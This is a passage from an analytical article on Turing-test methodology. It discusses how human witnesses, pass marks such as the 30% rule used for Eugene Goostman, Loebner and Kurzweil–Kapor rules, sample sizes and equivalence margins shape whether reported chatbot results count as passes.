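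Most recordings lasted 20 to 60 seconds. The researchers sorted them into five-second bands and found no significant trend in accuracy for human speakers (p = 0.10), voice systems (p = 0.31) or scripted speech (p = 0.11). Apart from the shortest band, which had only five verdicts, the share of people judged human ranged from 65% to 84%, with the highest share at 50 to 55 seconds. It fell to 72% in the longest band. The researchers didn't assign the lengths at random, and all these conversations were short, so the result doesn't show whether five minutes would be enough to correct a mistaken verdict.

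The next table compares human pass rates across test designs. The Royal Society figure comes from tests in London in 2014, in which judges met a person and a program side by side but gave a separate verdict on each. It covers the 30 people who were paired with the chatbot Eugene Goostman. *Can machines think?* (Warwick and Shah, 2015) reports that judges called five of these people machines and were unsure about two.

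| Human witnesses | How judges met them | Judged human |
|---|---|---|
| Cynthia Clay, 1991 | Text, one witness at a time | 7 or 8 of 10 |
| People beside Eugene Goostman, 2014 | Text, two witnesses at once | 23 of 30 (77%) |
| People in the main text tests, 2023–2025 | Text, two-party | 66% to 73% |
| English speakers, 2026 | Recorded speech | 86.7% |
| Chinese speakers, 2026 | Recorded speech | 70% |

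These rates also depend on how willing the judges were to answer "human". In the speech study, players called about 16% of the voice systems' recordings human. Combined with the rate for people, this gives a d′ of about 1.5. Players were slightly biased towards answering "machine" (c = 0.22), perhaps because only about a third of the test recordings had a human second speaker. Without that bias, they would have judged about 77% of people to be human.

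### What a poor human witness does to the score

In a two-party test, the human pass rate is the benchmark for a machine. A machine can exceed this rate, as GPT-4o did with undergraduates in 2025, although it is sometimes called a ceiling. Unconvincing human witnesses lower the benchmark without changing the machine's own pass rate.

In a three-party test with a forced choice, the machine wins whenever the judge mistakes the human for the machine. Suppose that judges can tell cooperative human witnesses from a certain machine with a d′ of 1. The machine then wins 24% of its games against them. If uncooperative witnesses, who give short answers and ignore questions, usually seem less human than the machine, so that d′ is −0.5, the machine wins 64% of its games against them.

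An experimenter could recruit witnesses from either of two pools, one in which 90% are cooperative and one in which half are. For the two-party rates in the table, judges use a fixed cut-off midway between their average impressions of the machine and of a cooperative person.

| | 90% cooperative | 50% cooperative |
|---|---|---|
| People's two-party pass rate | 64% | 43% |
| Machine's two-party pass rate | 31% | 31% |
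| Machine's three-party win rate | 28% | 44% |

The machine and the judges are the same in both columns. Over 100 three-party games, 28 wins would show that judges could reliably tell the machine from people. Dull witnesses would raise the machine's wins to 44, which would not differ significantly from chance, and many experimenters would say that it had passed.

A dull witness may also lose the judge's attention. At the Royal Society, the human witnesses' conversations were much shorter on average than the machines'. Eugene kept asking judges about their jobs and home towns, and Warwick and Shah describe several of the people tested alongside it as dull. One woman told a judge about her disappointing school exam results. The judge decided she was a machine and that Eugene, who claimed to come from Odessa, was a human who spoke English as a second language.

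*Fundamental Artificial Intelligence*, by Shah, Warwick and colleagues, reports a more striking case from Bletchley Park. The person in that game wrote sensibly about a recent trip to see *Avengers Assemble* and about travelling by train, but asked the judge nothing. The machine claimed that its guinea pig squealed Beethoven's "Ode to Joy" every morning, and asked about the judge's job. The judge mistook each for the other. Nothing the person wrote was obviously machinelike, so the person seems to have been misjudged because the machine was more entertaining.

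### The opposite of the ELIZA effect

The confederate effect and the ELIZA effect are opposite errors. In the ELIZA effect, people read meaning into a program's replies that isn't there. Warwick's judge missed the meaning of the joke because it depended on a television series the judge didn't know.

In a two-party test, a more suspicious judge mistakes fewer machines for people but also mistakes more people for machines. Judges can reduce both errors only by getting better at telling people and machines apart.

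In a forced choice between a person and a machine, a judge who mistakes the machine for the human also mistakes the person for a machine. These errors can occur separately if judges give a verdict on each witness, as they did at Bletchley Park. Judges there mistook the machine for a human in eight of the 60 games that paired a person with a machine. In four of these games they called both witnesses human, and in the other four they also called the person a machine. At the Royal Society, the judges of two of the five misjudged people called both the person and Eugene machines. In a forced choice, those judges would have had to pick one of the two as the human, and they might have picked Eugene.

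### Instructions and incentives for human witnesses

Experimenters can make human witnesses more useful by giving them a clear task. In *What Role Does the Hidden Human Play in the Turing Test?*, Hill asks whether these witnesses may refuse a question, lie or sulk, and whether they can win or lose. She argues that a test isn't conscientious if the answers to these questions differ from one attempt to the next.

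Telling a witness to "be yourself" doesn't answer her questions. At Bletchley Park, Shah and colleagues also asked witnesses not to help the machines by seeming machinelike, and gave an example of a program's reply: "I can't deal with that syntactic variant yet." This may have discouraged witnesses from posing as computers, but it didn't explain how to help a judge. Clearer instructions would tell witnesses to answer ordinary questions, explain any joke or reference the judge seems not to understand, and withhold only details that could identify them. Experimenters should publish these instructions with the machine's prompt, especially if only the machine receives a persona.

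Hill suspects that a witness given any objective will look for tricks. She considers a test in which neither witness knows that a judge is evaluating them. This would prevent tricks but also remove the person's reason to help. Some of the human speech in the 2026 study came close to this, since it was from collections made for other purposes.

A bonus like the one Rahimov and colleagues offered could give witnesses a reason to make an effort. The first Loebner contest honoured its most human witness, though Shieber and Seibel name different women as the recipient. Rewards might backfire if witnesses start performing their idea of a human. One of Jones and Bergen's judges got "human imitation vibes" from a real person. Experimenters could test this by offering the bonus to a randomly chosen half of the witnesses.

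These measures suit an experiment that asks whether a machine can match people who are trying to be recognised as human. They would be less suitable for comparing a chatbot with strangers online, many of whom give short answers and don't care whether anyone thinks they are human. For that comparison, experimenters should recruit ordinary users and keep those who give dull answers. In both kinds of experiment, they should decide which witnesses to exclude before seeing the verdicts, because removing only the people judged to be machines would make the machine look worse than it was.

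### Matching witnesses and checking each one

Human witnesses should also resemble the person the machine claims to be. Eugene's role as a Ukrainian teenager gave judges a reason to excuse its odd English and gaps in its knowledge. Teenagers who speak English as a second language would be a better comparison for such a character than native English-speaking adults, although the result would then apply only to people like them. Judges and witnesses also need enough shared background for judges to interpret the answers, though they needn't know the same television series. If a judge mistakes a person's unfamiliar English for a machine's, the choice of participants may explain the error more than the machine's performance does.

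Control games in which both witnesses are human can show how often judges mistake a person for a machine. In 2008, the organisers included 24 such games among the machine–human pairs, which Shah describes as the first use of these controls. The Bletchley Park tests included 30. Judges must know that both witnesses could be human, because expecting one machine per pair may cause the very errors the games are meant to measure. If judges have to label one of the two a machine, the overall error rate will always be 50%, but the games can still show which people are misjudged most often.

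Results for each person matter because a few witnesses can have a large effect. Warwick's six conversations made up 4% of all those with human witnesses at Bletchley Park, so even if every other witness had passed every time, he alone would have lowered the human pass rate to 96%. He was also a questionable choice of witness because, as an organiser, he knew much more than an ordinary participant about how the programs behaved and what the experiment was testing.

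Repeated games with the same person also provide less information than the same number of games with different people. At the Royal Society, 30 human witnesses played 150 games, five each. If verdicts on the same person had a correlation of 0.2, the variance of the overall human pass rate would be 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8 times as large, and the 150 games would give about as much information as 83 games with different witnesses. Experimenters should therefore use as many witnesses as they can and publish each one's results. They should also make each machine face the same witnesses equally often, so that no machine faces dull witnesses more often than the others do.

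## When has a machine passed?

*My view on the chatbot claiming to pass the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2014) quotes a University of Reading announcement that a computer program "has passed the Turing test for the first time". The program was Eugene Goostman, the chatbot that posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy. Judges had recognised it as a machine in 20 of its 30 games. It passed because the organisers had set the pass mark at 30%, and it would have failed under most other criteria.

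### Eugene Goostman and the 30% line

Eugene was one of five programs in the Royal Society tests of June 2014. Each program met all 30 judges, who labelled it "human", "machine" or "unsure" after five minutes. Warwick and Shah held that a program passes if judges fail to identify it correctly in more than 30% of its games. Ten of the 30 judges (33%) failed to identify Eugene as a machine. The rates for the other four programs were between 7% and 27%.

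Nine judges would have been exactly 30%, so the pass depended on a single verdict. It also depended on how the organisers counted. At least three of the ten judges had answered "unsure" about Eugene, so at most seven of the 30 (23%) had called it human. Warwick and Shah also considered adding three judges who had recognised Eugene as a machine but were wrong or unsure about the person beside it, which would have given 13 of 30 (43%). They preferred 33% because they took Turing's phrase "right identification" to refer only to the machine.

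Luck could easily have made the difference too. A program that escapes detection in 25% of games in the long run will escape in ten or more of 30 games about one time in five, and five programs had a chance to do so.

A more basic objection is that Turing never made 30% the pass mark. In HuffPost UK's *Why Eugene Goostman Did Not Pass the Turing Test*, Jack Copeland argued that Warwick and Shah had mistaken a forecast for a rule. In 1950 Turing predicted how well computers would play the game in about fifty years. Two years later he said that a machine would need at least a hundred years to pass. If fooling 30% of judges for five minutes counted as passing, his first prediction would put a pass at about 2000 and his second at 2052 or later. He may have changed his mind in between, but the 1950 sentence begins "I believe that in about fifty years' time", which suggests a forecast rather than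 a rule.

Harnad's *The Turing Test Is Not A Gallup Poll* calls the 30% figure a throwaway remark about progress. Shieber's *No, the Turing Test has not been passed* (2014) adds that the forecast concerns a much easier task than the test itself, in which judges must do no better than chance. Shieber thinks one could argue that ELIZA had fulfilled the forecast decades earlier. That may overstate ELIZA's ability, but it won 27% of its five-minute games against Prolific workers in 2026. Imperial College London's *DoC Professor disputes whether computer 'Eugene Goostman' passed Turing Test* points out that PARRY fooled 48% of psychiatrists in 1972, although the psychiatrists only read transcripts.

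If these critics are right, the 2014 result fulfilled Turing's forecast about 14 years late, as Copeland himself allowed, but it wasn't a pass. It is weak even as a fulfilled forecast. A judge at the event told Shieber that the five minutes covered both conversations and that replies were often slow, so judges might manage only four or five exchanges with each witness. Warwick and Shah have since made more modest claims. *The importance of a human viewpoint on computer natural language capabilities* (Warwick and Shah, 2016) still lists 30% as the criterion for Turing's three-party test, but describes their experiment as a step towards understanding how people think.

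### Standards set by people

Turing's 1950 paper does include something closer to a scoring rule. He asked whether judges would be wrong as often with a machine playing as in the game between a man and a woman. Temtsin and colleagues followed Copeland in using this rule. Their judges were right in 43% of man-woman games, so a machine would have had to fool judges in about 57% of its games to match the men.

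This rule partly corrects for poor judges, because careless judges make more mistakes in both games. But it also makes the machine's pass mark depend on how well the men act. If the men fooled judges in only 10% of games, a machine could pass by doing the same, even though judges would recognise it in the other 90%.

Most recent experimenters use a 50% win rate instead. This makes sense in a three-party test but not in a two-party one, and Giunti gives a criterion that covers both. A machine meets his absolute criterion if judges are at least as likely to take it for a human as they are to correctly recognise a person. In a three-party test, that means a win rate of at least 50%. In a two-party test, the machine's pass rate has to be at least as high as people's.

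In Giunti's example, judges call the machine human in 50% of conversations and call actual people human in 75%. The machine fails the absolute criterion, although a newspaper might report that judges couldn't tell it from a human. By the signal detection formulas, it would win only about 32% of three-party games.

Giunti also describes relative criteria, which measure how close the machine comes to human performance. In his example, the machine is 25 percentage points short of the human rate, or two-thirds of the way there. Relative criteria help compare machines that all fail. In 2024, GPT-4 and ELIZA both failed the absolute criterion, but GPT-4 was far closer to passing. Neither kind of criterion protects against unconvincing human witnesses, who lower the standard the machine has to reach.

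### The Loebner medals

The Loebner Prize had three levels of success. The bronze medal went each year to the program that the judges found most humanlike, so a program could win it without fooling anyone. In 2011 the medal came with $4,000, according to the University of Exeter's *Loebner Prize*.

The silver medal, worth $25,000, required a program to convince half of the judges that it was human. The gold medal, worth $100,000, was for a version of the "Total Turing Test", in which the machine must also handle sights and sounds. Hugh Loebner, the prize's founder, added this condition after critics complained that the test was too shallow (Powers, 1998, *The Total Turing Test and the Loebner Prize*). The first winner, in 1991, had fooled half the judges by sticking to "whimsical conversation" as its only topic, and it showed no sign of understanding anything.

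Powers suggested running the gold medal test like kindergarten "show and tell". The organisers would give each participant an object to examine with whatever senses they had and discuss, so that the test would not penalise a deaf or blind person. Powers also reported that half of the judges were now AI experts, which he expected to make ELIZA's tricks useless for winning the silver medal.

An annual contest with a fixed pass mark also gives programs many chances to pass by luck. Suppose a program has a 30% chance of fooling each judge, and there are 12 judges, as there were in 2008. It will fool at least six of them in about 12% of contests. If it entered every year for ten years, it would have about a 71% chance of winning the silver medal at least once.

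### Two-hour interviews

Kurzweil's bet with Kapor that a computer will pass by the end of 2029 has the most demanding written rules. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) puts the stake at $20,000. Kurzweil would have gained from an early pass, but he found Eugene Goostman unconvincing and expected a long period of dubious claims.

Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, sets out the procedure. A committee chooses three judges and three human witnesses whom the judges don't know. Each judge interviews the computer and the three people by text for two hours each, so one trial involves 24 hours of conversation. All four witnesses may invent their life histories. The computer then has to pass two tests:

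- at least two of the three judges must call it human;
- when the judges rank the four witnesses from least to most human, the computer's median rank must equal or exceed that of at least two of the three people.

The first test alone would be unreliable with so few judges. A computer that each judge recognises 70% of the time would fool two or more of them in 22% of trials. The ranking makes a lucky pass less likely but an unlucky failure more likely. A computer so humanlike that the judges ranked the four witnesses at random would pass the ranking test only 56% of the time, even with ties counted in its favour.

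The rules require at least three trials in a session but don't specify how many the computer has to pass, and passing one out of three is much easier than passing all three. The committee, which consists of Kurzweil, Kapor and a third member (or their replacements), decides such details. Forecasters seem to expect a pass anyway. Barnett (2020), in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, put the question to users of the forecasting site Metaculus, whose combined estimate has stood at 85%.

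### Passing because the sample is small

A win rate of exactly 50% is rare even for a perfect imitation, so experimenters have to allow for chance. Jones and Bergen counted a machine as having passed if its win rate was not significantly below 50%. Segersven and Henttonen required that judges' accuracy did not differ significantly from chance. The two rules give different results for very convincing machines. GPT-4.5, with a win rate of 73%, passes under the first rule but fails under the second if read literally, because the judges' accuracy was significantly below chance.

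A more serious problem with both rules is that a result can fail to reach significance either because the machine is as convincing as a person or because the experiment was too small to show that it isn't. The next table shows how much this matters, using one-sided tests at the usual 5% level.

| Games | Fewest wins that are not significantly below 50% | Chance that a machine with a true win rate of 35% passes |
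|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 (20%) | 91% |
| 30 | 11 (37%) | 49% |
| 100 | 42 (42%) | 9% |
| 1,000 | 474 (47%) | Practically zero |

A researcher could help a mediocre machine pass by stopping after ten games. Jones and Bergen acknowledge that their criterion requires confirming a null result, and offer ELIZA's low win rate as a safeguard. But an experiment large enough to detect ELIZA, which judges easily recognise, can still be too small to detect a machine that wins 42% of its games.

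With undergraduates as judges, LLaMa with its persona won 49 of 108 games, or 45%. Jones and Bergen report a z of −0.96, which corresponds to a one-sided p of 0.17, though the paper prints 0.08. Neither value is significant. The 95% confidence interval for the true win rate runs from about 36% to 55%, so students might find LLaMa more convincing than their fellow students, or they might recognise it nearly two times out of three. A machine with a true win rate of 42% would pass about half the time in a study of this size.

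GPT-4.5 without its persona is another doubtful pass. It won 32 of 76 games with Prolific workers (42%), which was not significantly below 50% (P = 0.09). If it had won at the same rate over twice as many games, it would have failed.

The Finnish test was even smaller, and its result is compatible with a win rate for ChatGPT 5.2 anywhere from 32% to 65%. Segersven and Henttonen had expected the machine to fail, so they are very unlikely to have chosen a small sample to help it. Under the rule, however, the uncertainty still counted in the machine's favor.

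A machine can fail a Turing test even when the sample is small. Restrepo Echavarría's judges correctly identified ChatGPT-4 in nine of ten games. Rahimov and colleagues say the games took place over WhatsApp and lasted about seven minutes each. Judges who were guessing would get nine or more right only about 1% of the time, so ten games were enough to reject chance.

Giunti did not think this settled the matter, because the judges' true accuracy could have been as low as 56%. He also disputed Restrepo Echavarría's claim that nobody had run a serious test before, arguing that two-party experiments are also valid. Both points are reasonable, but they don't turn the result into a pass. The ten games are good evidence that judges could recognise this machine, but they give little indication of how easily. They also don't show that it would fail the 30% rule in the long run, since a machine with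 a true win rate of 30% would win at most one of ten games about 15% of the time.

### Stating a margin in advance

An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the machine. Before the experiment, the researchers decide how large a shortfall they are willing to ignore. If they choose ten percentage points, the machine has to show that its true win rate is above 40%. They then follow these steps:

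1. Calculate the machine's win rate, p, over n games.
2. Calculate its standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n).
3. Subtract 1.645 standard errors from the win rate.
4. Count the machine as having passed if the result is above 40%.

With students, LLaMa's win rate was 45.4%, with a standard error of 4.8 points. The lower limit is therefore 37.5%, and LLaMa doesn't pass. It hasn't clearly failed either, because its win rate was not significantly below 50%. The 108 games were too few to tell whether it passes. In the fifteen-minute games with Prolific workers, LLaMa won 55.6%, with a standard error of 4.0 points. The lower limit is 49%, so LLaMa passes.

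Small samples make this test harder to pass. To show that its true rate was above 40%, a machine would need seven wins in ten games, 49 in 100, or 426 in 1,000. Jones and Bergen's criterion would require 474 wins in 1,000 games. A very large experiment can detect a shortfall of three or four points, but researchers who have chosen a ten-point margin have already decided that such a shortfall doesn't matter.

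With a ten-point margin, a machine that is as convincing as a person needs about 155 games to have an 80% chance of passing. Halving the margin to five points would require about four times as many. A two-party test needs more conversations because researchers also have to estimate the human pass rate. If that rate is about 70%, a ten-point margin would require roughly 260 conversations with the machine and 260 with people.

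The four steps describe a non-inferiority test, which sets no upper limit. A full equivalence test would also require evidence that the machine's win rate was below 60%. Whether to add this condition depends on what "passing" means. Rahimov and colleagues argue that a machine should never do better than 50%, and that a higher score is a sign of a badly run experiment. This goes too far, because a person with an unusually engaging manner might also win more than half of their games against other people. But Jones and Bergen concede that a machine which people find significantly more human than humans might be said to have failed a test of indistinguishability.

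With both limits, no three-party result from 2014 to 2026 counts as a pass. Judges chose GPT-4.5 with its persona as the human too often. The intervals for GPT-5, LLaMa and ChatGPT 5.2 each cross at least one of the limits.

The choice of margin is a matter of judgement. A ten-point margin is less strict than it may sound, because it allows a win rate as low as 40%, which corresponds to a d′ of 0.36 and means that judges would recognise the machine in three games out of five. By the earlier conversion, GPT-4 would have fallen just inside this margin in 2024, although its pass rate was 13 points below the human rate.

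### The published results compared

The next table applies four criteria to three-party results. "At least 50%" is the standard for the Loebner silver medal, and the last column uses the ten-point margin without an upper limit. The count for Eugene Goostman includes "unsure" verdicts, and the count for the Finnish test includes each undecided verdict as half a wrong one.

| Machine and test | Games judges got wrong | More than 30% | At least 50% | Not significantly below 50% | Shown to be above 40% |
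|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4, Restrepo Echavarría, 2025 | 1 of 10 (10%) | No | No | No | No |
| GPT-4-Turbo, no time limit, 2025 | 1 of 37 (3%) | No | No | No | No |
| ELIZA, up to 5 minutes, 2026 | 31 of 133 (23%) | No | No | No | No |
| Llama 3.2 1B with persona, enhanced test, 2025 | 9 of 31 (29%) | No | No | No | No |
| Eugene Goostman, 2014 | 10 of 30 (33%) | Yes | No | No (p = 0.049) | No |
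| GPT-4.5 without persona, Prolific, 2026 | 32 of 76 (42%) | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| LLaMa with persona, students, 2026 | 49 of 108 (45%) | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| ChatGPT 5.2 in Finnish, 2026 | 17.5 of 36 (49%) | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| LLaMa with persona, 15 minutes, 2026 | 84 of 151 (56%) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5 with persona, 15 minutes, 2026 | 89 of 150 (59%) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
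| GPT-4.5 with persona, up to 5 minutes, 2026 | 185 of 254 (73%) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The choice of criterion doesn't matter for the first four machines or the last three. It decides the result for the four in between. Eugene Goostman was remarkably close to passing Jones and Bergen's criterion as well. With one more mistaken judge, its score would not have been significantly below 50%. (The comparison is rough, because judges in 2014 could answer "unsure" or give both witnesses the same label.)

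Only GPT-4-Turbo has been tested against the man-woman standard, and it failed. None of these machines has been tested in two-hour interviews under the rules of the Kurzweil–Kapor bet.

In two-party tests, the most important comparison is with the human pass rate.

| Machine | Machine judged human | People judged human | More than 30% | At least 50% | At least the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
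| ELIZA, 2024 | 22% | 67% | No | No | No |
| Bots in "Human or Not?", 2023 | 40% | 73% | Yes | No | No |
| GPT-4 with best prompt, 2023 | 49.7% | 66% | Yes | No | No |
| GPT-3.5, 2024 | 50% | 67% | Yes | Yes | No |
| GPT-4, 2024 | 54% | 67% | Yes | Yes | No |
| GPT-4o, 2025 | 77% | 71% | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Jones and Bergen's 2024 test of GPT-4 is the clearest case of a disputed pass. Judges took GPT-4 for a human more than 50% of the time, but it failed Giunti's absolute criterion.

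### Can a criterion hold still?

A good criterion should give the same result for the same machine next year and in another laboratory. None of the numerical rules does this, because the judges can change while the pass mark stays the same. LLaMa with its persona won 45% of its games with students and 65% with Prolific workers, so with a 50% pass mark it would fail with the students and pass with the workers. Segersven and Henttonen conclude that the outcome of a Turing test doesn't depend on the model alone. They would use the test to compare how machines fare in different communities, without expecting a universal result.

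Verdicts can also change with time. Jones and Bergen expect results to shift quickly as people revise their ideas about machines. They quote the writer Brian Christian, once a human witness in a contest, who thought the year after a machine first passed would be the year most worth watching, because people would then have to learn to seem more human. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued in 2024 that our conception of intelligence changes as machines improve. If so, people might interpret the same test results differently from one year to the next.

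The psychologist Robert French doubted the test for a different reason. In *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (French, 1990), he accepted that a machine able to pass would be intelligent, but argued that no computer could pass unless it had experienced the world as people do. People have countless unconscious associations, which come from having a body and growing up among other people. A judge can test for these with what French called subcognitive questions, such as how well a made-up word would suit a perfume or a brand of floor cleaner. In *Peeking behind the screen* (French, 2000), he concluded that the test was too hard and too centred on humans to be a reasonable test of general intelligence.

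The computer scientist Peter Turney replied in 2001 that experience might not be necessary. His program, PMI-IR, estimated the associations between words by counting how often they occurred together on 350 million web pages. *Why co-occurrence information alone is not sufficient to answer subcognitive questions* responded that PMI-IR failed even on simple questions of this kind because it ignored context. The paper added that a clever judge could identify the computer even if it answered many of these questions well.

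Language models have made Turney's case much stronger. They also learn from text, but they do take account of context, and judges who asked them about human experiences did badly. This doesn't refute French, because his claim concerns the best questions a judge could ask, and most of these judges made small talk. To test his claim, researchers could collect several hundred people's ratings of made-up words and compare them with a model's. Each of the model's ratings might look plausible on its own, while the whole set showed that they came from a machine. A judge would need many such questions, though, because people's ratings also differ.

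If French is right, requiring that no question can expose the machine is a stable criterion but useless for measuring progress, because a machine that has not lived a human life would always fail it.

#### Fixing the protocol and the panel

A more practical approach is to repeat the test at regular intervals and keep its conditions as constant as possible. In every round, researchers would use the same interface, time limit, margin, question wording and instructions to human witnesses. They would also recruit judges and witnesses from the same sources and include ELIZA and LLaMa-3.1-405B as reference machines. Machines tested in the same round would then be directly comparable, which is rarely true of machines from different studies.

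Researchers can't easily keep the panel of judges comparable from one test to the next. Judges who stay on will become more practised and eventually expert, while new recruits will have spent another year reading text from chatbots. The reference machines can reveal a change in the judges but can't fully correct for it. For example, if judges learn that slang is not a reliable sign of a human, LLaMa's terse teenage persona would do worse but a more formal persona might do better, so no single adjustment would be right for both.

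Developers can also prepare for a protocol that never changes. Jones and Bergen found a persona that worked on their public website and then used it successfully in their main experiments. A company with a commercial reason to pass could do the same with far more trials. The Kurzweil–Kapor rules make this harder by leaving the details to a committee, but results are harder to compare if the committee changes those details between sessions.

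#### Requiring that nobody can tell

The other approach is to let anyone try. The machine passes only if no available judge or detector can reliably tell it from a person. Rahimov and colleagues propose a similar test with longer and more varied tasks, expert judges, and access to the internet and to other AI systems. They would say a machine that stayed indistinguishable throughout had reached human-level intelligence, at least in the virtual world.

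GPT-4.5 and LLaMa with their persona have already failed by this standard, because GPTZero could usually pick out the human in the transcripts of their games. That failure will last, because the transcripts are fixed and a change in public opinion can't remove a difference that a detector has found in them. A pass would be much less secure, because a better detector might soon find a difference that earlier ones missed.

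The standard also counts differences that no reader would care about. A machine might answer every question as a thoughtful person would but still fail because it used slightly too many commas. Researchers would also have to retest any detector that seemed to work, just as they would an unusually accurate judge. If they tried 20 detectors that were no better than guessing, there would be a 64% chance that at least one reached significance at the 5% level.

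No criterion, then, makes both passes and failures stable, but failures can be stable. Once a judge or detector has repeatedly told a particular machine from a particular group of people under a fixed protocol, later tests with weaker judges can't undo that result. A pass always depends on which judges and detectors the machine has faced so far, so researchers who announce one should list them, along with the date and the margin they chose beforehand.
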